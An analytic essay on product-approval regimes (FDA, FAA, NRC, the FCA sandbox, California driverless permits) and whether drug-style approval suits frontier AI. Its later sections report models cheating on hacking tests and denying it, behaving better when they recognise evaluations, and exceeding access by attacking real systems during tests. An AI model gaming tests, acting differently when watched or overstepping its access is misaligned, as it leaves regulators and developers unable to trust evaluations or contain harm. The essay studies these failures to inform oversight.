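The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies on companies far more. An aircraft maker needs a type certificate for its design, a production certificate for its factory and an airworthiness certificate for each finished plane. To get a type certificate, the maker first agrees with the FAA on which safety rules apply, including special conditions for features the existing rules don't cover. They then agree on how the maker will show that the design meets each rule, whether by calculation, laboratory test or test flight.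 The maker does most of the testing. FAA engineers review selected results, and FAA pilots fly the plane. The process often takes five to nine years.

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check everything, so it delegates many of the checks to the manufacturer's own employees. The FAA (2026) describes Boeing's unit as "an independent group within the company that represents the FAA". When the 737 MAX was under review, the unit had roughly 1,500 members, and the FAA office overseeing it had about 45 staff. These employees know the aircraft well, but Boeing pays their salaries and loses money if they delay a plane.

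The FAA certified the first MAX in 2017 by amending the original 737's 1967 certificate. An amendment is quicker than a new certificate because many unchanged parts need to meet only the older rules. Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training for 737 pilots, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the MAX required that training.

The MAX had larger engines, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down if a sensor showed it pointing too high. MCAS at first worked only at high speed, but Boeing later extended it to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser, a control surface on the tail, about four times as far. The software still relied on a single sensor. The FAA officials responsible for pilot training did not know about the extension and let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.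 Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those officials. The FAA had also delegated approval of the relevant safety assessment to Boeing.

In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air 737 MAX, which crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA told pilots how to respond and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. That December the agency estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157. China grounded the plane the next day, and the FAA followed two days later.

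The two crashes killed 346 people, and the grounding lasted 20 months. According to Air Freight News, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. That process had allowed a dangerous change to look minor. The decision to let the plane keep flying after the first crash is harder to excuse, because by December the FAA had an estimate of the danger and the power to ground the plane.

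### Reforming delegation

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The FAA must now approve each person who joins a company's delegated unit and assign its own advisers to the unit's members. Managers who unduly pressure those members face fines. Makers must tell the FAA about systems that can change a plane's flight path without the pilot's input. Before delegating a decision about a critical new feature, the agency must check the maker's assumptions about how pilots will react.

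The law also created an expert panel, which reported in February 2024 that Boeing employees who represented the FAA were still vulnerable to retaliation. According to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024), the agency accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing. Seven weeks before the report, a section of the fuselage had blown off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because four bolts were missing, though nobody died. The reforms to design approval would not have caught this fault because it occurred in production.

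The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. *FAA Oversight of Boeing 737 and 787 Production* (2024), a report from the inspector general, found that the agency had no criteria for returning this authority and had not required Boeing to give enough detail about complaints of undue pressure.

In September 2025 the FAA and Boeing began issuing certificates for some planes in alternate weeks. This was a sensible test because if Boeing's staff had been passing planes that the FAA would have stopped, the agency should have found more faults in its own weeks. Findings were similar in both sets of weeks over eight months, so the FAA let Boeing certify all new 737 MAX and 787 planes from July 2026. But Boeing knew the FAA was comparing the results. The test also covered only finished planes, so it gives little evidence of whether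 Boeing's delegates would now challenge a design like MCAS.

The FAA's own judgment can also fail, so taking decisions back from a company helps only if the regulator listens to its own experts. AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue* reports that an FAA review board left some of its accident investigators' concerns about a MAX engine device unaddressed.

### Nuclear reactors

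The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) traditionally licensed a power plant in two steps, first issuing a construction permit and then an operating licence. A company could therefore spend billions of dollars on a plant without knowing whether it would be allowed to run the plant. Since 1989, companies have been able to apply for a combined licence instead. They can also get a site approved before choosing a reactor, or get a standard design certified for use at many sites.

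NuScale, an American company, applied for certification of a small reactor at the end of 2016. The application ran to 12,000 pages, with another two million pages of supporting documents. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission finished their safety review in August 2020, after about 42 months, but the Commission did not certify the design until January 2023. The Commission certifies a design by issuing a federal regulation, which has its own lengthy procedure, so a faster technical review would have removed only part of the six-year wait.

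World Nuclear News' *NuScale SMR receives US design certification approval* reports that NuScale spent more than $500 million and two million hours of labour preparing the application. A responsible company would have done some of this engineering anyway, so these figures overstate the cost of regulation.

The NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022) blames both sides for the inefficiency. It says that NuScale applied before finishing important tests, then had to redesign its emergency cooling valves during the review. NuScale asked for 60 days to answer each question instead of 30, and met that target about 70% of the time. The NRC had given NuScale no estimate of the review's cost and could not clearly link its staff's hours to the most serious risks. But the review also had benefits, including design changes that addressed, among other problems,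 a way the nuclear reaction might restart during emergency cooling.

NuScale's first customers, a group of utilities based in Utah, cancelled their plant in November 2023 as its expected cost rose. NuScale had already asked the NRC to approve a more powerful version of its reactor, and the NRC did so in 2025.

### Is the nuclear regulator too cautious?

President Trump's order *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025) blames the NRC for the lack of new reactors. Between 1954 and 1978 the United States authorised 133 reactors that companies later completed. Of those authorised since, only two have entered commercial operation. Trump argues that the NRC guards against remote risks while ignoring the harms of delay, including pollution from other sources of power.

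But licensing has not been the only obstacle. The NRC had completed combined-licence reviews for 14 new reactor units by 2022, and companies have finished building only two of them. The Steady State's *A Step Too Far*, which opposes the order, blames rising costs and unreliable supply chains for driving utilities towards gas and renewables. Some of those costs may come from regulation, especially when a regulator demands design changes after construction has started. The licence figures therefore weaken the case against the NRC but do not refute it.

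The two sides also disagree about whether small doses of radiation cause harm. The NRC assumes harm is proportional to dose, with no safe minimum. On that assumption, if a dose of one sievert adds five percentage points to a person's risk of fatal cancer, giving a million people a thousandth of a sievert each would cause about 50 deaths. If doses that small are harmless, it would cause none, and money spent on preventing such doses would be wasted. The order says the NRC's assumption lacks a sound scientific basis. In a 2006 review, the National Academies judged it the best fit to the evidence, although any effect of such small doses is very hard to measure.

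Congress had already moved towards the critics' position. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 directs the NRC not to "unnecessarily limit" nuclear power or its benefits to society. In the terms used for Heron, the NRC must count b as well as h. The law also cut fees for companies developing advanced reactors. The NRC now charges them $154 an hour for some of its work, instead of the standard $337.

The 2025 order went further by requiring a final decision within 18 months on any application to build and operate a new reactor, and within a year on any application to keep an existing one running. The deadline is paused only if the applicant fails to do its part. A missed deadline doesn't grant the licence, whereas under the 1938 law it would have cleared a drug. The order caps the hourly fees that the NRC can charge, so the agency bears the cost of a slow review. This gives the agency a reason to work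 faster, but also a reason to stop asking questions once it can charge no more.

So far, the NRC has set only an 18-month target for its safety evaluation, counted from the day it accepts an application, and has left binding deadlines for final decisions to a later rule. TerraPower applied in March 2024 to build a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *The NRC Issues Construction Permit for Terrapower's Natrium Reactor*, the NRC expected its safety evaluation to take 27 months and finished about eight months early. The Commission authorised the permit in March 2026, almost two years after the application. TerraPower still needs a separate licence to operate the plant (NRC, 2026). The review was much quicker than NuScale's, but TerraPower had spent years discussing its design with the NRC before applying, and a construction permit requires less detail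 than a certified design.

The NRC is also changing who examines an application and when. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that hearings on public objections will start during the technical review. This should save time without lowering the standard. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the NRC has also limited its independent safety committee's work to novel and safety-significant issues. This change is riskier because somebody has to decide what counts as novel, and an applicant can make a new feature seem minor, as Boeing did when it presented MCAS as a modest addition to a familiar plane.

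Former regulators worry most about political control. Burns and Ostendorff (2025), in *The Importance of Maintaining Nuclear Safety*, support a more efficient NRC but object to the White House's role in rewriting safety rules and to the removal of a commissioner before his term ended. They warn that one serious accident could set the industry back, as Three Mile Island did in 1979. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, denies that the agency has lost its independence and says "we will not issue a decision if it's not safe" (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*). The order gave the NRC until November 2026 to finish rewriting its regulations, but it will miss that deadline by months.

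### Financial sandboxes

Supervised trials let a company start on a small scale and get wider permission later. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened its regulatory sandbox in 2016 for firms that want to try new financial products on real customers. A firm must show that its product is new, could benefit consumers and is ready to test. The FCA then agrees with the firm on limits for the trial and safeguards for customers. Trials usually last a few months. A firm that needs a licence can get a restricted one for the trial and ask the FCA to lift the restrictions later.

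Limits work well in finance because they can cap the damage. If a firm lets 500 customers transfer up to £1,000 each, their total losses cannot exceed £500,000, and the FCA can require the firm to set that amount aside. This avoids leaving a developer unable to pay for the harm it causes.

In the sandbox's first year, the FCA accepted 50 of 146 applications, and 41 of those firms went on to run tests. The FCA reported that about 90% of the firms that completed tests in the first group were moving towards a wider launch. But it had chosen promising firms, so many might have succeeded without its help. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering the sandbox. That is good evidence that the sandbox helps firms, but it doesn't show whether it protects customers better.

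### Driverless taxis in San Francisco

Driverless cars can injure people who never agreed to take part in a trial. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) therefore issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and opening a service to the public. Another agency, the Public Utilities Commission, decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them.

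In October 2020 Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, won permission to test cars without a driver. A year later the DMV let it offer rides in parts of San Francisco from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles an hour and not in heavy rain or fog. In June 2022 the Public Utilities Commission let Cruise charge fares in up to 30 cars. On 10 August 2023 the commission allowed paid rides throughout the city at any hour, although the fire department had complained that driverless cars were getting in the way of its crews. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and Cruise agreed to halve its fleet at the DMV's request.

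On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about them. According to the DMV, Cruise had shown officials a video that ended before the dragging. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that employees had tried to play the whole video and that a poor connection may have interrupted it, but that they had not mentioned the dragging. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report about the crash. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

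The permits let the DMV respond proportionately. It first asked for a smaller fleet, and when it later suspended driverless operation, it still allowed tests with a safety driver. The trial had also revealed common problems, such as cars blocking fire crews, before thousands of driverless cars were on the road.

Cruise's record of about five million driverless miles was much less informative about rare disasters. American roads have about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, so even a system ten times as deadly would have had a 52% chance of causing no deaths over that distance. Regulators therefore have to look at near misses and less serious crashes, and they depend on the company to report them fully, which Cruise, like Boeing, failed to do.

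The rules for the five products differ most in how they handle updates.

| Product | What triggers review | Who tests | Who pays | How updates are handled | How permission is withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Plans to sell a Class III or most Class II devices | Maker; the FDA checks the evidence | Maker, including a fee to the FDA | Significant changes need a new submission unless an approved plan covers them | The FDA can order a recall or withdraw approval |
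| Aircraft | A new design, a major change or a newly finished plane | Maker; the FAA joins some tests | Maker pays for tests and delegates; public funds pay for the FAA | Major changes need an amended certificate; delegates approve many smaller ones | The FAA can ground planes or suspend a certificate |
| Nuclear reactors | Plans to build or operate a plant | Applicant; the NRC runs some analyses itself | Applicant, including hourly fees | Licence amendment, except for changes with little effect on safety | The NRC can order a shutdown or revoke the licence |
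| Products in the UK financial sandbox | A firm's request to run a trial | Firm, with real customers | Firm | Firm agrees changes to the trial with the FCA | The FCA can end the trial or restrict the firm's licence |
| Driverless taxis in California | Each step from supervised tests to paid rides | Company, on public roads | Company, including permit fees | Company needs approval to expand where or when its cars operate | The DMV can suspend a permit immediately |

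## Does drug-style approval fit frontier AI?

The FDA can refuse a drug because it knows what the drug is, who makes it and what the trials found, and because a company would struggle to sell it in secret. Carpenter and Ezell argue that an approval rule works only if the regulator can identify the product and the firms behind it, has tests that measure the product's risks, can see how it is developed and tested, and has power over anyone who goes ahead without permission. Drug regulation took most of a century to meet these conditions. In 2024 they thought that frontier AI might not meet them yet, but that better tests and experience with lighter rules could bring it closer. By late 2026, the condition closest to being met was that regulators can identify the firms, while the need for tests that measure risk had become harder to meet.

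### Is there a fixed product to approve?

Every packet of a drug contains the same molecule, so the FDA can combine results from thousands of patients, and the pill a doctor prescribes in ten years will be the same as the one in the trial. A frontier model, however, can change within a week of approval. Its developer, and often its customers, can fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of examples) or connect it to tools such as a web browser. A model that can only describe a flaw in a hospital's software becomes more dangerous when someone lets it run programs, even though the model itself is unchanged.

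A model's abilities also depend on how much computing power it uses to answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of o1, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem before answering. Such models do better on many tasks when they have longer to think, so a customer who pays for more computing gets a stronger product. A regulator would have to test the model at the most expensive setting anyone might use, and guess what users will be able to afford next year.

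The regulator therefore needs a rule for when a changed model counts as a new one. A strict rule would make a developer apply again after every small correction, while a loose one would let it add a dangerous ability to an approved model, much as Boeing extended MCAS. The FDA's change control plans would help with updates that a developer can describe in advance, but developers often learn what a general-purpose model can do only after training it. Each change also weakens the evidence from earlier use. If a developer replaces a model after six months without a serious incident, the regulator has to judge how much of that record applies to the replacement.

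One model can also be released as two products. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it said they were the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and is open to the public. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviews their shared system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and risks. A regulator that could only approve or refuse the underlying model would have to let everyone use Mythos or let nobody use Fable. A workable approval would have to cover a particular combination of model, safeguards and permitted users.

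Drug law offers a precedent for allowing a dangerous product under tight controls. Thalidomide was unacceptable as a sedative for pregnant women, but in 1998 the FDA approved it for a complication of leprosy, under a programme that restricts who may prescribe it and requires precautions against pregnancy. A pharmacist enforces those controls in person, whereas the barrier between Fable and Mythos is largely software that users can attack remotely. Users who get past it have something close to Mythos. The regulator would therefore need to test the safeguards as thoroughly as the model, and test them again when either changes.

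### Who has to apply?

The companies that build frontier models are easy to find. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten in the United States, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval works best in an industry with a few large firms, because a regulator can get to know them and they can afford staff to deal with it. But cheaper training methods could let many smaller developers enter the industry.

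The firms that turn a model into a service are much harder to supervise. They choose its tools and instructions and decide how closely to watch its users, so they may affect the risk as much as the developer does. In medicine, the equivalent work falls to doctors and pharmacists, who can lose their licences or face lawsuits if they do it badly. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) adds that doctors and insurers can refuse to recommend or pay for a drug that the FDA should not have approved, as Medicare largely did with Aduhelm. AI has few such checks, and it has nothing like the supervision that banks receive. According to Carpenter and Ezell, American government agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners to supervise banks in 2022.

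### Can tests measure the danger?

Drug regulators know where to look for most kinds of harm. The liver breaks down many medicines, for example, so researchers have spent decades learning how to detect liver damage and how often it becomes fatal. If no one in a 3,000-patient trial suffers liver failure, the FDA can be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000 and weigh that figure against the drug's benefits. The inference works because later patients resemble those in the trial, and because a liver reacts to a drug the same way whether or not anyone is studying it.

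Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for the worst harms from frontier AI. There is no large sample of releases from which to estimate how often a new model leads to an attack on a hospital, and the next model may enable an attack nobody has seen before. Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty for cases where people can list the possible events but cannot assign them probabilities. Carpenter and Ezell think AI may be harder still, because some of the possible harms may be ones nobody has thought of. Drug trials have large samples and well-defined risks, and they consider AI's lack of both perhaps the most important obstacle to drug-style approval.

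Developers and governments try to fill the gap by red teaming, in which experts try to provoke a model into dangerous behaviour. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress tests that financial regulators use, which also cover only the scenarios that somebody has thought of. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the tests of the American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did not include a severe enough fall in house prices, and both companies later needed a government rescue. A regulator has good reason to refuse a model if a red team finds a serious fault, but a team that finds nothing may have looked in the wrong places.

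Some tests of AI produce useful frequencies. A regulator can count how often a model completes a simulated break-in, or how often its safeguards block a forbidden request, and can repeat the test thousands of times without endangering a patient. But these scores need checking, because a high one may reflect a flaw in the test rather than skill at hacking. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models in a British government study had cheated on hacking tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. This problem may be shrinking, since Cawley (2026) reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

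### When a model recognises the test

An AI model, unlike a liver in a drug trial, may react to being studied. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested. In December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the government, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening. A Chinese news report on the institute's work, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), said that in one pre-release test Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases whether it might be in an evaluation. The test was an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model acts as its developers intend.

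This does not mean that Mythos 5.2 behaved differently in 96% of cases, since a model that identifies a likely test may still behave as usual. But a regulator who sees only good behavior in tests cannot tell whether the model behaves as well in ordinary use.

Suppose that a safe model never misbehaves and an unsafe one misbehaves in one of every 100 ordinary tasks. A regulator who runs 300 tests has a 95% chance of catching the unsafe model. If the regulator was 80% confident at the start that the model was safe, seeing no misbehavior in those tests raises that confidence to 99%, above the 90% that Heron needed.

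Now suppose that the unsafe model behaves well whenever its reasoning includes the possibility that it is in a test, which happens in 96% of runs. It then misbehaves in only one of every 2,500 tests, so 300 tests have an 11% chance of catching it. A clean result raises the regulator's confidence that the model is safe from 80% to 82%, so the regulator should refuse the model whatever the tests find. Running 25 times as many tests would solve the problem in this example, but no number would be enough if the model detected every test.

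That is the worst case, and the evidence on what models actually do is mixed. When Anthropic examined signals inside Mythos 5.2 during its automated audit, awareness of a test appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 (cheema, 2026). In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, which is what a regulator would most need to know.

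*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment in which Fable 5.2 faced a task designed to tempt it into taking an improper shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned that the task measured its behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds more widely, a regulator who announced a test could underestimate the rate of such shortcuts by a factor of about five.

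Safety tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference, but correct and false descriptions of what it measured moved the results substantially in opposite directions. A regulator who takes test results at face value could therefore wrongly reject a model that misunderstood the test.

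Improvement from one model to the next is hard to interpret for the same reason. Anthropic and AISI agree that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in one set of tests, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains it. The problem extends to Chinese models. In June, Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) reported that the lab Neo Research had found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could tell when they were in a test. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reported that Chinese models had shown almost no such ability a few months earlier.

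Bad behaviour in a test remains good evidence. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated an incident in which Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people unconnected with its test. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers not to dismiss misconduct just because the model thought nothing was real. A regulator can refuse a model with some confidence after a bad result, but has much weaker grounds for approving one after a good result.

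Testers are trying to close the gap between tests and real use. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company to see whether the models would sabotage safety work and could tell the simulation from real use. UK AISI has also built a tool that makes such scenarios more realistic. In other tests, UK AISI found that every model tested, including Anthropic's Mythos Preview, could still reliably distinguish the test scenarios from real use when asked.

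A regulator could rely less on how a model behaves before release and more on evidence from inside the model and from actual use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that pre-release tests are necessary but should no longer be the main means of control. It recommends staged release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation, which would make approval of a hosted model more like a temporary licence.

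### What can the regulator see?

The FDA learns of a new drug's trials before they start, and hospitals and doctors know about them too. An AI developer can train a model and test it without anyone outside the company knowing. Carpenter and Ezell describe how this could mislead a regulator, either because it sees only some of a lab's tests or because customers use a modified version of the approved model that the regulator never sees.

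Government testers often depend on a developer's consent. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). AISI tested Mythos 5.2 before its release, but had no power to require access.

AI regulators' lack of information is partly an argument for approval. The FDA sees so much because companies cannot sell a drug without showing the agency their data, and an AI regulator with the same power would not have to rely on voluntary disclosure. It would therefore be circular to reject approval because regulators lack information that only approval would give them. AI Now argues that scientists understood little about the way many drugs worked until the FDA gave companies a reason to find out. It also argues that regulators have the most leverage before a product goes on sale, and that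 their power falls sharply afterwards.

Large training runs are easier to detect than private tests because they need big data centres and a lot of electricity. Companies that rent out computing power could report these runs. But this approach would miss a developer that found a way to train a dangerous model with much less computing power.

### Harm before release, and beyond the border

A rule that applies only at release cannot prevent harm that happens before it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One case, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic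 missed it in an initial search of about 141,000 transcripts and found it only in August.

AISI's own tests also caused harm. AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, with the public version's safeguards switched off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Approval tests can therefore be dangerous, as clinical trials can. An AI regulator would need to review the plans for containing a test, as the FDA reviews trial plans.

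Developers can also use a model internally without releasing it, for example to write software or trade on financial markets. Refusing approval might even encourage this, because the developer would still own an expensive model and would want some return on it. The model would also remain worth stealing. A drug the FDA rejects can sit in a company's freezer with little risk that anyone will steal and use it, but a thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards.

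Open-weight models pose the same difficulty even when nobody steals them. In 1937 the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to collect Massengill's poisonous elixir, and recovered the 234 gallons that remained, according to *Certified Safe*. Inspectors could not do that with weights that thousands of people have downloaded. If the developer is abroad, an American regulator may not be able to examine the model in the first place. Regulators can threaten to keep a foreign drug company out of a profitable market, but that threat means little to a lab that gives its model away.

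Other countries could adopt similar rules. Carpenter and Ezell point out that Europe once had looser drug rules than the United States and moved towards American standards, even though competition might have been expected to lower standards. Common standards matter more for AI than for drugs, because a dangerous model on a server in Belgium could harm a hospital in Ohio, while a bad drug sold only in Belgium posed little danger to patients there. A few countries that stay outside common standards can therefore do more damage with AI.

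### A gate before training

*Certified Safe* proposes two gates to control these earlier dangers, modelled on how the FAA certifies aircraft designs. A developer planning to train a model using more than a set amount of computing power must first get a training authorisation. The developer submits the model's details, a timetable and a forecast of how its abilities will develop, and the regulator verifies that agreed safety and security measures are in place.

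While the model trains under supervision, the regulator lists the requirements it must meet before release, and the developer plans an experiment to test each one. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks them. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a deployment card that states how the developer may release the model and what precautions must continue afterwards.

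Suppose Heron's developer forecasts that the model will find simple flaws in software, and a check halfway through training shows that it can already find serious ones. The regulator could demand better protection against theft before training continues. Under a release rule, the regulator might not learn that Heron existed until months later, when the developer had already been using the model internally.

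The first gate is easier to justify as a security check than as a judgment about the model. Before training there is no model to test, so a regulator who refused permission because Heron might become too capable would be relying on a forecast, and nobody would find out if it was wrong. Inspectors can check locks, passwords and staff vetting without predicting what the model will do.

*Certified Safe* acknowledges that the second gate is not ready, because nobody has a complete list of requirements for showing that a model is fit for release, or reliable experiments to test each one. The threshold might also cover safe models, and a developer might secretly use an unapproved model internally. The paper recommends starting work on better tests and on ways to track large training runs before any law requires them.

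The paper's case for copying the FAA is weaker than it looks. It cites only two deaths in American commercial aviation from 2010 to the time of writing, despite more than ten million flights a year. That figure excludes the two 737 MAX crashes because they involved foreign airlines. Aircraft engineers also understand what makes planes crash far better than AI researchers understand what makes models dangerous.

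### Should the model or its use need approval?

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, drew on interviews with 20 experts and concluded that the most capable general-purpose models might pose risks at least as severe as those of the FDA's Class III devices. It recommends that developers notify the regulator of large training runs, without needing permission, and get approval before putting a model on the market. Independent auditors would contribute evidence, as might trials in realistic conditions.

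The institute would also have existing agencies approve some high-risk uses. For instance, a health regulator might examine a cancer-advice service built on an approved model, including the tools and instructions the service had added. This would partly solve the problem of products changing after the developer sells them. Sites that host models for download would have to restrict or remove harmful ones.

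All this would need a large regulator. The institute says an EU agency for AI would need well over the staff and revenue of Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, which has more than 1,000 staff and revenue of £140 million. It also concedes that the cost of compliance could favour large developers, that the FDA's methods may miss risks that spread across the economy, and that regulators might rely too heavily on the industry's expertise.

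AI Now is more guarded. It takes no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency, and it draws lessons from the FDA without proposing to copy it. It thinks FDA methods fit finished applications best, because a regulator can test whether a product does a known job safely. Identifying every possible harm of an underlying model in advance is, it says, "potentially intractable". For those models, AI Now would at least require detailed documentation, and it suggests borrowing from how financial regulators handle risks to the whole financial system.

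AI Now also wants developers to prove that their products work. The debate about AI has concentrated on harm, but a regulator cannot weigh benefits against harms if the only evidence of benefit is the developer's marketing. Sales are also poor evidence, because the buyer is often not the person affected. A bank may be happy with a loan assessment system that wrongly rejects some applicants.

Whether to require approval for the model or the application depends on the harm. For a faulty loan system, AI Now's application-level approach seems better, since the regulator can examine the system's decisions about real applicants. It would achieve little against cyberattacks, because criminals will not submit their applications for review. Approving the model itself therefore makes the most sense for deliberate misuse and other catastrophic harms, although premarket tests measure those harms least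 well.

### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate mainly the developer rather than the model. Their illustrative rule covers any company that spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion in a year on developing general-purpose AI. They argue that a training-compute threshold is a poor guide to danger, because smaller models can outperform larger ones and the amount of computing is difficult to define. For instance, a regulator would have to decide whether to count failed training runs and the computing used to generate training data. A rule triggered by dangerous abilities would be worse, since it would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities.

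They compare AI developers to banks. A pill that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous because its maker gets careless, but a bank's failures can suddenly make a sound account risky. A hosted model is like the bank account because its safety depends on the company continuing to protect it and monitor its use.

The approach avoids having to decide when a model is new. A covered developer might have to report regularly on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found. It might also have to report separately on any big decision that could cause severe harm, whether it called that decision a launch, an update or an experiment. The rules could also cover the company's internal use of models, its protection of research secrets and its defences against sabotage by employees.

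| Activity | Approval at release only | Two gates in *Certified Safe* | Rules for large developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer trains a powerful model | Not covered | Needs permission above the computing threshold | Covered |
| Large developer uses the model only internally | Not covered | Covered, but secret use is hard to detect | Covered |
| Large developer updates an approved model | Covered if the update counts as a new model | Depends on the terms of the deployment card | Covered |
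| Small firm modifies an open-weight model | Covered in principle, hard to detect | Not covered unless it uses enough computing power | Not covered |
| Foreign lab publishes weights | Little practical control | Little practical control | Little practical control |

Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what a covered company must do, mentioning options from publishing information to constant inspection of the kind nuclear plants face. A legislature could therefore use their spending threshold to decide which companies need approval for a major release. That would solve some of the definitional problems, but a model might still recognise the regulator's tests.

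Companies might try to stay below the threshold by dividing their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would be obvious in such a small industry, and that courts could treat the subsidiaries as one company, as they already do in other areas of law.

Ball and Ramakrishnan are much less confident about dangerous models that fall behind the frontier. If a firm can spend $50 million to reproduce abilities that cost a leading lab $2 billion two years earlier, a rule that applies only to large developers will not cover it. They admit they have no very good answer. Strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty, and might not work without close international cooperation. They favour heavy investment in making critical infrastructure harder to attack, which would probably mean giving its defenders wide access to frontier models.

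## Who decides whether a frontier model is released in the United States?

No American law requires developers to get permission before releasing a frontier model. But in 2026 federal officials took one company's newest models off the market and influenced when another company could launch its own. They used informal requests, a voluntary testing programme and an old power over exports, and explained little of their reasoning in public.

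### An order that disclaims licensing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was considering an order under which such models would be released only once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). CSIS, a Washington think tank, reported in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* that technology companies and others in the White House resisted the idea.

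President Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May, with executives from the leading labs in attendance, but postponed the ceremony that day. He said, "I didn't like certain aspects of it" (Görgen, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, 2026). The draft gave the government 90 days to review a model. The order Trump signed on 2 June allowed 30 (Semafor, *Trump signs AI order after delay*, 2026). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his post as White House AI czar in March, reportedly helped persuade Trump to wait and dropped his objections once the review was shorter (Brennan Center, *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy*, 2026).

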